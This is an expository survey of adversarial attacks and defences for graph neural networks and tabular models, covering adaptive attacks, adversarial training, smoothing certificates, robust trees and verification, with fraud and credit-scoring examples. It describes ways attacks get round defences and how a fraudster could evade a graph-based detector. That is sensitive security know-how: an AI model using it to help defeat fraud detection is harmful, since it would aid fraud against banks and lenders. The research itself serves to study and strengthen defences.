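$$L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S)\big) + a\,\|S-\mathbf{A}\|_F^2 + b\,\|S\|_1 + c\,\|S\|_* + d\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on the training nodes, and the second keeps $S$ close to the original graph $\mathbf{A}$. The other three favour a graph with few edges, a low rank and similar features at both ends of each edge. The numbers $a$ to $d$ set how much each term counts.

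### Limiting the influence of a neighbour

A defence can change how a node combines information from its neighbours instead of looking for false edges. In the earlier toy classifier, a node with a score of 0.2 had neighbours at 0.6 and 0.4, and one hostile neighbour at −2.0 pulled the mean below zero. The median of the four scores is 0.3, so a classifier that used the median would keep the original label. The attacker would need three hostile neighbours to make the median negative, but their scores would not have to be extreme. Three neighbours at −0.3 would be enough.

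Soft-Median-GDC uses a smooth approximation of the median, because networks are easier to train with functions that change gradually. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to features with high variance. GRAND instead changes how the network is trained. It randomly blanks out node features, combines the remaining features across each node's neighbourhood, and teaches the model to give the same answer for every randomly altered copy of the features.

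### Attacks designed for each defence

An attacker who knows that a defence uses a similarity filter can search only among edges that pass it. But researchers who proposed defences usually tested them with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic et al., NeurIPS 2022) sorts 49 published defences by mechanism. Eleven clean the graph, 20 change the training and 18 change the architecture. Almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the specific defence.

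They chose the seven defences described above before running any experiments, and tuned each one to make it more robust without losing accuracy on clean data. Then they designed attacks against these defences. Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to break, and SVD-GCN took three days.

Many defences block gradients, which was the main obstacle. When a threshold drops an edge, the gradient no longer shows how keeping that edge would change the prediction. Mujkanovic and colleagues removed such thresholds during the search and put them back for the final test. For SVD-GCN, they estimated how much of each new edge would survive the low-rank approximation and searched for edges that would survive. Many of the edges they found led to high-degree nodes.

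The attack on Pro-GNN needed more adjustment because, at first, the altered graph only harmed a model trained from the same random starting point as the one attacked. The researchers got around this by attacking several models with different starting points, picking one at random for each step of the search.

They measured robustness over many budgets at once. For attacks on the whole graph, their score is the area between the model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. For example, a defended GNN might start at 84% accuracy and fall in a straight line to that network's 60% when the attacker changes 8% of the edges. If an adaptive attack needs only 5% of the edges to do this, again in a straight line, the area shrinks by 37.5%. At a budget of 4%, accuracy is then 64.8% instead of 72%.

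Adaptive attacks lowered such scores by 40% on average, which, as the example shows, doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points. Some defences did much worse than average. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was below 24% after the attacker changed only 2% of the edges. Most defences that beat the undefended GCN did so only slightly. GRAND and the soft median kept some of their advantage in some settings, but less than their inventors had reported.

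Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median. A filter that removes false edges can't restore genuine ones that the attacker has deleted.

Image researchers had gone through the same thing a few years earlier. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images. The next year, Anish Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences that merely made gradients hard to use. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that graph researchers had ignored this lesson. The thresholds and low-rank approximations in their experiments obstructed gradients similarly.

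Graph models that were more accurate on clean graphs also tended to be more robust, whereas robust image models usually lose some accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that stronger graph defences may also reduce accuracy.

The attacker in these tests knew the model, its parameters and the whole graph, and the main experiments covered only Cora-ML and Citeseer. In attacks on single nodes, the attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the node had, which is often enough to change the node's correct label as well. But the tests allowed the same budgets against the undefended GCN, so these assumptions don't explain why the defences improved on it so little.

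### An attacker who does not know the defence

A real attacker may know nothing about the defence. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested this case on a much larger scale in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They ran 453,461 experiments, counting each training run as one, and used 354,501 of them to tune the models before any attack. They tested seven attacks, six of which were published methods, including Nettack and PR-BCD. The seventh was a simple baseline that picks nodes by their degree and features and changes edges to them, without gradients or a surrogate model.

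The six datasets were three citation graphs in which linked nodes mostly share a class (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed), two graphs of Wikipedia pages in which they mostly don't (Squirrel and Chameleon), and the larger arXiv graph. For the smaller graphs, Ngo and colleagues split the data in five ways, ran each test three times per split and attacked 50 correctly classified nodes per run, so each percentage in the table is based on 750 attempts. The table shows how often an attacker who could change one edge in Cora misled a plain GCN and GNNGuard.

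| Attack | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 13.20% | 6.27% | 15.47% | 6.93% |
| Fast gradient attack | 27.87% | 6.67% | 30.00% | 7.47% |
| Nettack | 29.60% | 6.80% | 33.47% | 7.47% |
| Projected gradient descent | 29.33% | 6.80% | 31.73% | 6.93% |
| PR-BCD | 32.13% | 8.13% | 32.80% | 8.93% |
| SGA | 26.27% | 8.40% | 29.33% | 9.60% |
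| GOttack | 28.53% | 8.40% | 33.33% | 10.27% |

Against the GCN, PR-BCD succeeded more than twice as often as the baseline. Against GNNGuard, PR-BCD succeeded in 61 of 750 attempts and the baseline in 47, a gap smaller than the usual variation between runs. The optimised attacks had chosen their edges to fool an ordinary GCN, and GNNGuard seems to have removed most of the advantage this gave them. Across the three citation graphs, the baseline was the most damaging attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models and in 18 of 45 poisoning tests.

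GNNGuard was the strongest defence on the citation graphs, followed by GRAND. On Chameleon, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions, but only because GNNGuard had removed every edge in the graph. It filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, and linked pages in Chameleon often belong to different classes and look dissimilar. An attack success rate of zero can therefore mean that the model no longer uses the graph.

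The choice of targets also had a large effect. Many attack papers follow Nettack's choice of targets, which ignores how many edges a node has. Ngo and colleagues attacked 10 nodes that the model classified with high confidence, 10 that it classified with low confidence and 10 chosen at random. They also attacked the 10 nodes with the most edges and the 10 with the fewest. Even without a defence, attacks misled the models on only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most edges.

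They conclude that earlier tests exaggerated how fragile GNNs are. But this conclusion depends on the attacker's budget, which they capped at five edge changes regardless of how many edges the node had. Geisler and colleagues let the budget grow with the node's degree, and their attack succeeded on nearly every target in the arXiv graph. The fixed budget better matches a fraudster who can make only a few extra payments.

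Tuning the attacked model also changed the results. For SGA's poisoning attack on GIN, another common type of GNN, the success rates on tuned and untuned models differed by 15.27 points on average. Tuned models were generally easier to fool on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to fool on PubMed. Tests on models with default settings may therefore overstate or understate the danger.

Most of the attacks didn't finish on the arXiv graph within the 120-hour limit. Of the three that did, SGA was the strongest. It misled a GCN on 36.67% of targets with one edge and on 58.67% with five.

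Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks tailored to a particular defence. They did run PR-BCD with the defended model's own gradients and found little difference from using a surrogate's. This is weak evidence that knowing the defence doesn't help, because Mujkanovic and colleagues had found that gradients are often misleading until the attacker removes the thresholds that block them.

The two studies are therefore consistent. GNNGuard stops most single-edge attacks computed without knowledge of it, but loses much of its robustness against attacks designed for it. A fraudster may not need to know much about the defence to evade it. If he guesses that the bank ignores links between dissimilar accounts, he can trade with honest accounts that resemble his own, which he can find without computing gradients.

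Newer defences still leave this problem partly open. *Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) presents a detector that flags accounts whose features don't fit those of their neighbours. The detector needs no examples of fraud, and Bayram and Cordy set its threshold to flag about 5% of genuine accounts. On phishing accounts in the Ethereum payment network and banned users on Reddit, it separated attacked from genuine accounts with an AUROC of at least 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). But in two of the four attacks, the fraudster's neighbourhood was random noise, which should be easy to recognise. Only a separate stress test included an attacker with access to the detector's gradients.

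*GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects GNNs that developers adapt to a new task by adding learned values to the node features instead of retraining the network. The paper reports tests against adaptive attacks, but describes them as attacks designed for seven earlier types of defence. If so, an attack designed for the new defence might do more damage.

### A model that remembers the clean graph

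Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training, the defence that remained effective for images. Xu and colleagues, who adapted projected gradient descent to attack graphs by changing their edges, reported in 2019 that adversarial training made a GCN more robust.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found that most of this gain had another cause. (Four of the six researchers had also written the paper on over-robustness.) All eight earlier studies of adversarial training that they reviewed were transductive, so the model had already seen the clean test nodes and their edges. A developer could then store a copy of the clean graph $G$ and use it whenever an attacker submits an altered graph $\tilde{G}$:

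$$\tilde{f}(\tilde{G}) = f(G).$$

The model $\tilde{f}$ gives the same predictions under every attack and is as accurate as the original model $f$. By the usual measures it is perfectly robust, but only because it ignores its input. A bank could not use it to judge an account opened this morning, because no clean copy of that account exists.

Nobody had built this trick in deliberately, but self-training, a common training method, has a similar effect. The developer first trains a model on the labelled nodes and uses it to predict labels for all the others, including the test nodes, then trains the final model on these predictions. Because the first model saw the clean graph, the final one learns the predictions that a model would make for each test node if the graph had not been disturbed.

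Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training on Cora, with an attacker that changed 10% of the edges. Self-training alone produced most of the robustness, and adding adversarial training helped only slightly. Adversarial training without self-training could even make the model less robust. When they combined both methods with a more flexible network and a very strong attacker during training, accuracy stayed almost constant however many edges the attacker changed at test time. The network had memorised which features went with which predicted label, so it no longer needed the edges.

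### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

In the inductive setting, memorising the training graph doesn't help. Gosch and colleagues removed the test nodes, usually 10% of the graph, before training and added them back afterwards. They also replaced the GCN with GPRGNN, which first computes class scores $H$ for every node from its own features and then combines them over longer and longer distances:

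$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^{k} H\right).$$

Each multiplication by $\hat{A}$, the adjacency matrix with the GCN's degree weights, extends the averaging of scores by one step along the edges. The softmax turns the result into probabilities. A GCN averages in a fixed way, whereas GPRGNN learns the weights $\gamma_k$. Suppose a node's own score is 0.6 and an attack has pushed the average around it to −0.4. With weights of 0.3 for the node and 0.7 for the average, the result is −0.1 and the label flips. If training under attack moves both weights to 0.5, the result is 0.1 and the label stays the same.

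The model can learn to put nearly all its weight on the node itself. This happened on a small social network when the training attack was limited only by a budget for the whole graph, because the attacker could then replace a node's entire neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues therefore also limited the number of edge changes at each node, usually to half its number of edges, rounded down. Their attack, LR-BCD, ranks the possible edge changes by how much they help the attack and accepts each one only if the overall budget and the budgets of both nodes allow it. The model trained with this limit was robust and still used the edges.

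The table shows accuracy before and after an LR-BCD attack on the test nodes, with an overall budget equal to a quarter of their edges. The attack used each model's own gradients.

| Dataset | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0% → 45.3% | 74.2% → 50.8% | 73.7% → 70.1% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% → 48.5% | 83.5% → 57.0% | 83.3% → 74.4% |
| Cora | 79.9% → 47.9% | 81.8% → 61.7% | 82.4% → 70.0% |
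| PubMed | 77.4% → 52.8% | 78.8% → 54.0% | 80.5% → 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 74.6% → 35.4% | 72.8% → 49.7% | 73.3% → 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% → 15.8% | 40.0% → 28.4% | 37.8% → 33.8% |

Adversarial training cost almost no accuracy on clean data except on Squirrel, where GPRGNN lost about two points.

The architecture mattered about as much as the training. On Citeseer, an adversarially trained GCN kept 56.2% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 70.1% for GPRGNN. The soft median, which had survived adaptive attacks better than most defences, kept 61.5%.

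This test favours the model, because it had trained against the same kind of attack. Under PR-BCD, which has no limit for each node, the Citeseer model kept 60.9%, about nine points lower but still far above the GCN's 38.0%. The limit also makes the attack milder, because half of one edge rounds down to zero, so the attacker can't add or remove any edge at a node that has only one.

Gosch and colleagues averaged these results over only three random splits and tested changes to edges, not features or new nodes. On the arXiv graph, an attacker had to change twice as many edges as before to make the trained model perform worse than a network that ignores edges. The gains that Heijmans and colleagues reported for payment graphs are consistent with this result.

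### Guarantees from random copies of the graph

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated budget will succeed, whereas a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. Gosch and colleagues computed certificates with sparse smoothing, a method Bojchevski and colleagues published in 2020. The developer makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with a probability of 60% and adding each missing one with a probability of 1%. The model classifies a node in every copy, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

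An attacker who changes a few edges can only shift the mix of copies by a calculable amount. Suppose he adds one edge. Before the attack, the edge appears in 1% of the copies, and afterwards in 40%. Copies without it therefore shrink from 99% of the total to 60%. If a class wins 90% of the copies before the attack, the worst case is that all those copies lack the edge. After the attack they still make up

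$$0.90 \times \frac{0.60}{0.99} = 54.5\%$$

of the total, so the class keeps its majority whichever edge the attacker adds. If it had won only 80%, the result would be 48.5%, and there would be no guarantee.

The same calculation for other budgets gives the share of copies that a class must win:

| Edges the attacker may change | Share of copies needed |
|---|---|
| One deleted | 69.7% |
| Five deleted | 95.9% |
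| One added | 82.5% |
| Three added | 99.0% |

Deletions are easier to guard against because the random copies already lack most of the edges. Using different rates for deleting and adding edges suits sparse graphs, which have far more missing edges than existing ones. If both rates were 60%, almost every edge in the copies would be random.

Even at 1%, the noise is severe. A graph of 2,000 nodes and 4,000 edges, roughly the size of Citeseer, would keep about 1,600 of its edges in each copy and gain about 20,000 random ones. The next table shows the majority vote's accuracy on Citeseer without an attack, and the share of nodes whose prediction was both correct and guaranteed not to change.

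| Model | No attack | Any three edges added | Any five edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GPRGNN | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| Soft median | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |

Smoothing severely reduced the accuracy of the ordinary GCN, which scores 72.0% without it. The adversarially trained GPRGNN lost little accuracy, and nearly all its correct predictions were certified as robust. These certificates also support the results under attack, because they don't depend on how well an attack is designed.

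The guarantee applies to the majority vote of the model's predictions on random copies of the graph, not to its prediction on a single graph. It holds with 95% confidence because the developer can only estimate how often the model predicts each class across the copies. Gosch and colleagues needed 100,000 copies to reach that confidence. On a payment network of a million accounts, adding 1% of the missing edges would put about 5 billion random payments into each copy. A bank could add edges at a lower rate, but the model would then have to predict the same class on almost every copy for the guarantee to cover more than one added edge.

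Adding three edges is a large change for an account with two trading partners but a trivial one for a shop with thousands. The certificate also covers only edges between existing nodes with unchanged features, so it doesn't apply to a fraudster who opens new accounts.

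## Does adversarial training protect tabular models?

Adversarial training makes some tabular networks much harder to fool and leaves others useless. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) trained more than 200 neural networks to compare defences in *TabularBench*. They attacked each with CAA, which combines CAPGD and MoEvA2 and counts only altered rows that obey the dataset's rules.

Four of the five datasets and all five architectures come from earlier tests of CAA. The fifth dataset describes 17,584 programs, some of them malware, using 24,222 columns. The attacker may move a row by a straight-line distance of up to 0.5. As in the earlier tests, robust accuracy is the share of the most important class, such as bad loans, that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The table shows robust accuracy for ordinary training and for adversarial training.

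| Network | Phishing addresses | Lending Club loans | Botnet traffic | Intensive-care patients | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% | 94.0% → 95.0% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 94.1% → 97.1% | 60.9% → 66.6% | 94.0% → 96.0% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 40.8% → 94.0% | 50.3% → 52.1% | 95.0% → 92.0% |
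| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 95.3% → 95.1% | 63.8% → 45.2% | 93.0% → 93.0% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 5.3% → 58.4% | 97.0% → 99.0% |

(For STG on the patients, the paper's main table gives 50.3% before adversarial training, but its detailed results give 63.8%, as does the earlier paper on CAA.)

The paper reports that adversarial training helped in all cases, but its table contradicts this. STG got much worse on the loan and patient data, and TabNet failed on the loan and botnet data with either kind of training. On the malware data, CAA barely worked against any network, so there was little to improve.

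### Networks that flag almost everything

Robust accuracy leaves out legitimate addresses, so a network that classified every address as phishing would score 100%. Simonetto and colleagues also report precision, recall and overall accuracy on clean data, which show where this happened.

Adversarial training raises TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing addresses from 11.0% to 91.8%, partly because the model labels many more addresses as phishing. It flags about 59% of legitimate addresses after training, compared with under 5% before. On the patient data, the adversarially trained TabNet predicts death for nearly everyone and is right about only 10.4% of all patients. Among the STG networks listed for botnet traffic, the one with the highest robust accuracy, 98.3%, has a precision of 1.3%, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

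The opposite also happens on the loans, where the adversarially trained TabNet approves every application. STG's fall from 53.6% to 12.1% has a similar cause. Without an attack, it caught 66.4% of bad loans before adversarial training and only 15.6% afterwards. The attack got about a fifth of the caught loans through both before and after training, so the fall came mainly from STG flagging fewer bad loans rather than becoming much easier to fool. Lowering the threshold for flagging a loan might undo some of the damage.

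RLN's gain on the loans looks genuine. Its robust accuracy rose from zero to 63.0% after adversarial training, while the share of all loans it flags rose only from 43% to 45%. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one, fell only slightly, from 0.719 to 0.716. FraudBench also found that adversarial training helped on Lending Club, measured by PR-AUC, which a network can't raise by flagging more loans.

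### Adding synthetic rows

Since the strongest robust image networks train on synthetic images, Simonetto and colleagues tried training tabular models on synthetic rows, using five generators and 100 synthetic rows for each real one. They also tried Cutmix, which combines a random half of the columns from one row with the remaining columns from another row of the same class. For example, it might combine the amount of one repaid loan with the term and instalment of another, and the mixing itself does not ensure that the instalment fits the amount.

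Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, and in adversarial training the researchers attacked half of each. When the synthetic rows came from a generator called TVAE, VIME's robust accuracy on the loans rose from 10.4% to 66.1%, while the share of loans the model flagged rose only from 41% to 45%.

No method of adding synthetic rows helped in every case. Across 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, Cutmix was the best choice in seven, and adding no synthetic rows was best in four. Without adversarial training, Cutmix raised TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing addresses from 11.0% to 89.3%, though false alarms rose to about 24% of legitimate addresses. Cutmix lowered TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 8.9% to 1.8%.

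Simonetto and colleagues report that using synthetic rows without adversarial training can beat adversarial training alone on the phishing data. In their detailed results, this happened only when TabNet was trained with rows from two of the generators, and the two resulting networks flag 60% and 77% of legitimate addresses as phishing.

Training on synthetic rows also helped against larger changes. When the attacker could change a phishing address ten times as much as in the main test, the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained TabNet fell to zero, while the best version that also trained on synthetic rows stayed above 40%.

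### Testing a defence without the rules

A weak attack can make a helpful defence look harmful. Simonetto and colleagues repeated their tests with attacks that ignored the rules linking columns, and counted any invalid row as a failed attack. The table shows robust accuracy on the phishing addresses.

| Network | Ordinary training, rules ignored | Ordinary training, rules obeyed | Adversarial training, rules ignored | Adversarial training, rules obeyed |
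|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 8.9% | 57.8% | 56.7% |
| RLN | 90.1% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 56.2% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 49.5% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| STG | 59.6% | 58.0% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 11.0% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

Adversarial training raised RLN's robust accuracy from 10.8% to 56.2%, but a test that ignored the rules would have shown a drop from 90.1% to 56.6%. Such a test would also have made the ordinary RLN look like the most robust of the five networks without adversarial training, when it was one of the least robust.

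After adversarial training, the two attacks gave almost the same results on this dataset, but not on the loan data. There, the attack without rules left the adversarially trained VIME at its clean accuracy of 65.5%, while CAA reduced its accuracy to 10.4%.

### Training on cheap examples

Adversarial training needs many adversarial examples, and realistic ones are slow to generate. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* measured the time each attack took per example. For botnet traffic, projected gradient descent (PGD) took 0.12 seconds and FENCE, which keeps related columns consistent, took 0.95 seconds. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds and AIMED, which edits real program files, took 45.3 seconds. At these rates, generating 100,000 malware examples would take 52 days with AIMED and a little over three minutes with PGD.

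The paper tests whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples, which are easier to generate, protects a model against the realistic attack. It compares models trained on unrealistic examples with models trained on the same number of realistic ones, testing all of them against the realistic attack. It also tests whether training on more unrealistic examples would close any gap.

How well training on unrealistic examples protected the model varied by task. In botnet detection, training on PGD examples protected the model effectively against FENCE. In text classification, training on DeepWordBug examples gave only partial protection against realistic attacks such as TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. In malware detection, unrealistic examples gave practically no protection, and generating more of them didn't help.

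To explain this, the paper compared the directions in which the attacks moved an example, and how far they moved it. It measures distance by what it calls aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}.$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two examples, $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version of $x$, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest genuine example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. Suppose a malicious file is 4 units from the nearest harmless one. An attack that moves it by 3 units has an aggressiveness of 0.75, and one that moves it by 0.4 has an aggressiveness of 0.1. If the larger attack also changes different columns, training a model to resist the smaller one teaches it little about resisting the larger one.

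In the malware experiment, the unrealistic attacks moved examples in different directions from AIMED and much less aggressively. In the botnet experiment, PGD and FENCE moved examples in similar directions and about equally far. A bank could make the same comparison with a few hundred realistic examples before deciding whether to train on realistic or unrealistic ones.

This study, which is also the source of TabularBench's malware data, classifies MoEvA2, one of the two attacks in CAA, as unrealistic for malware because it changes columns rather than files. The networks' high scores on the TabularBench malware data show that they withstand changes to the columns, but a program that edits real files might still evade them.

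Slowness is less of an obstacle when an attack only has to obey rules between columns. CAPGD is 75 times faster than MoEvA2, according to Simonetto and colleagues' paper on CAA.

### Four attacks on a credit model

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) asked whether training against one attack protects a lender against others. They tested logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, using data from nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans.

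Their versions of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) can change a value by up to a tenth of its column's range. DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of the change. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some values to their column's minimum or maximum without using gradients.

The gradient attacks can change only four columns: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as credit cards, and the share of that credit in use. The noise can also change the loan's purpose and the applicant's postcode. For each defence, the training data contained 80% clean rows and 20% attacked rows, either from a single attack or from a mixture of all four. The table shows the transformer's ROC AUC.

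| Training data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

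Training on either FGSM or PGD protected against the other attack but didn't help against noise. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on the mixture, which was best or nearly best in every column.

The most striking figures are hard to take at face value. The transformer trained with FGSM caught 68.4% of defaulters when they left their applications alone and 94.4% when the attack altered them, so a dishonest applicant would be more likely to escape detection by not using the attack.

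Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attacks shift the columns by a fixed amount and that the model partly learns to recognise this shift. The attacks seem to have altered only the defaulters' rows, since each model classified the same share of good loans correctly with and without a gradient attack. The shift would then mark an applicant as a defaulter. It would be a much less reliable sign of default if borrowers who repay also exaggerated their incomes.

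The paper doesn't state whether the researchers recomputed the test attacks for each hardened model. An attack that followed the hardened transformer's own gradients should have made defaulters harder to catch, so the high scores suggest the altered rows were generated using another model. In that case, the table shows how well the defences resist transferred attacks, and an adaptive attack could do more damage.

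They repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another US marketplace, with about 3,900 test loans in each run instead of 62,600. The models were much weaker on these loans even without an attack, scoring about 0.70. FGSM lowered the ordinary neural network's score from 0.698 to 0.588. Training with FGSM raised the score under that attack to 0.811, again well above the 0.705 that the retrained network scored without an attack. The pattern therefore holds for a second lender, but its cause is still in doubt.

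Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't fully capture feasibility, borrowers' incentives or a lender's checks. For example, an applicant who earns $60,000 a year and pays $1,000 a month on debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 20%. If he claims to earn $70,000, the ratio must fall to about 17%, but the attacks can change income and the ratio separately. A lender may also be able to check credit-card balances with a credit bureau, whose records FraudBench treats as fixed.

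### Choosing a split for the worst case

TabularBench trains only neural networks, although boosted trees had the highest ROC AUC on four of its five datasets. Trees need another form of adversarial training because they have no useful gradients. In 2019, Hongge Chen and colleagues proposed building the attack into the choice of each split. An ordinary tree picks the column $j$ and threshold $t$ that best separate the training rows. A robust tree picks the split that does best after the attacker has moved the rows:

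$$\max_{j,\,t}\;\; \min_{x'_i \in B(x_i)} \; S(j, t;\, x'_1, \dots, x'_n).$$

$S$ measures how well the split separates the classes, and $B(x_i)$ contains every version of row $i$ that the budget allows.

Suppose a bank has five legitimate payments of 95 to 99 euros and five fraudulent ones of 101 to 105 euros. A split at 100 euros separates them perfectly. The accounts behind the fraudulent payments are all less than 20 days old, and those behind the legitimate ones are over 200 days old, except for one that is five days old. A split at 60 days misclassifies one payment, so an ordinary decision tree splits on the amount.

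If fraudsters can change the amount by up to 10 euros and the account's age by up to 10 days, all five can get below 100 euros, so the first split makes five mistakes in the worst case. None can reach 60 days, so the second split still makes one mistake, and the robust tree uses that split.

When many rows are near a threshold, the training algorithm can't check every combination of sides they could fall on, because ten rows already allow 1,024. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases: no row moves, all the nearby rows end up on one side, all end up on the other, or each one switches sides.

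A budget of 10 for both columns is arbitrary, though. Later work on cost-aware robust trees for security tasks sets separate limits for raising and lowering the value in each column. In the example, a fraudster can easily wait. If he can open an account 60 days early, all five fraudulent payments get past the age split as well, and neither column helps the bank. The robust tree's protection depends on an accurate estimate of how much fraudsters can change each column, and the cost budgets of Kireev and colleagues have the same difficulty.

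### What verification can prove

A developer can sometimes prove that no attack within the budget will work on a particular row. For example, the earlier toy detector adds the scores of three trees and flags a payment when the sum is positive. A payment of 150 euros at hour 3 from a known device scores 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6. The attacker may change the amount by 20 euros and the time by three hours, but not the device.

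The amount stays above 100 euros, so the first tree always gives 0.6. The second gives −0.2 at worst, if the attacker waits until 5 o'clock, and the third stays at −0.3. The lowest possible total is 0.1, so the detector flags every version of this payment. For a payment of 115 euros, the lowest total is −0.9, so the detector is not guaranteed to flag every version.

Adding up each tree's worst score is quick, but in a larger ensemble it can be too pessimistic, because one tree's worst score might require an amount below 100 euros and another's an amount above 200. The exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues excludes such contradictions, but its search takes much longer. Even if the solver stops early, it can report a distance within which it has ruled out every attack.

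Such a proof also covers attackers who must obey feasibility rules, but not changes beyond the budget. It applies to one row at a time, so a bank can prove that the detector would have caught altered versions of past frauds, but not that it will catch new ones. Testing only frauds also doesn't measure false alarms, so a detector that flags every payment would pass for every fraud.

### The price in clean accuracy

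Robust image networks are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. The phishing data in TabularBench offer the fairest comparison, because half of the addresses are legitimate and accuracy is therefore a meaningful measure. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points for VIME, 0.9 for TabTransformer, 1.2 for RLN, 5.8 for STG and 24.6 for TabNet. The mean drop is 6.6 points, close to the figure for images, but TabNet accounts for most of it.

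ROC AUC is more informative on the other datasets because most of them have one rare class. Leaving out TabNet and the malware data, 14 of the 16 networks either lost at most 0.007 or gained slightly. STG had the two larger losses, 0.024 on the phishing addresses and 0.030 on the loans. The credit models of Niewzwaag and colleagues lost equally little, as did the foundation models whose context Djilani and colleagues replaced with attacked rows.

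This doesn't show that robustness is easier to achieve on tables, because the budgets are so different. The image budget lets an attacker move all 3,072 colour values by up to 3% of their range, a total straight-line distance of up to 1.74. TabularBench allows a distance of 0.5 across the 63 columns describing a phishing address. If each column runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can move all of them by 6%, or a single one by half its range. The image attacker can therefore move further in total, but can change any single value much less.

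How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses also depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of zero, it is the same as ordinary training and loses no accuracy. A small loss may therefore only mean that the attacker could do little. There is also less performance to lose on the loan data, since an ordinary network in TabularBench ranks a bad loan above a good one only about 72% of the time.
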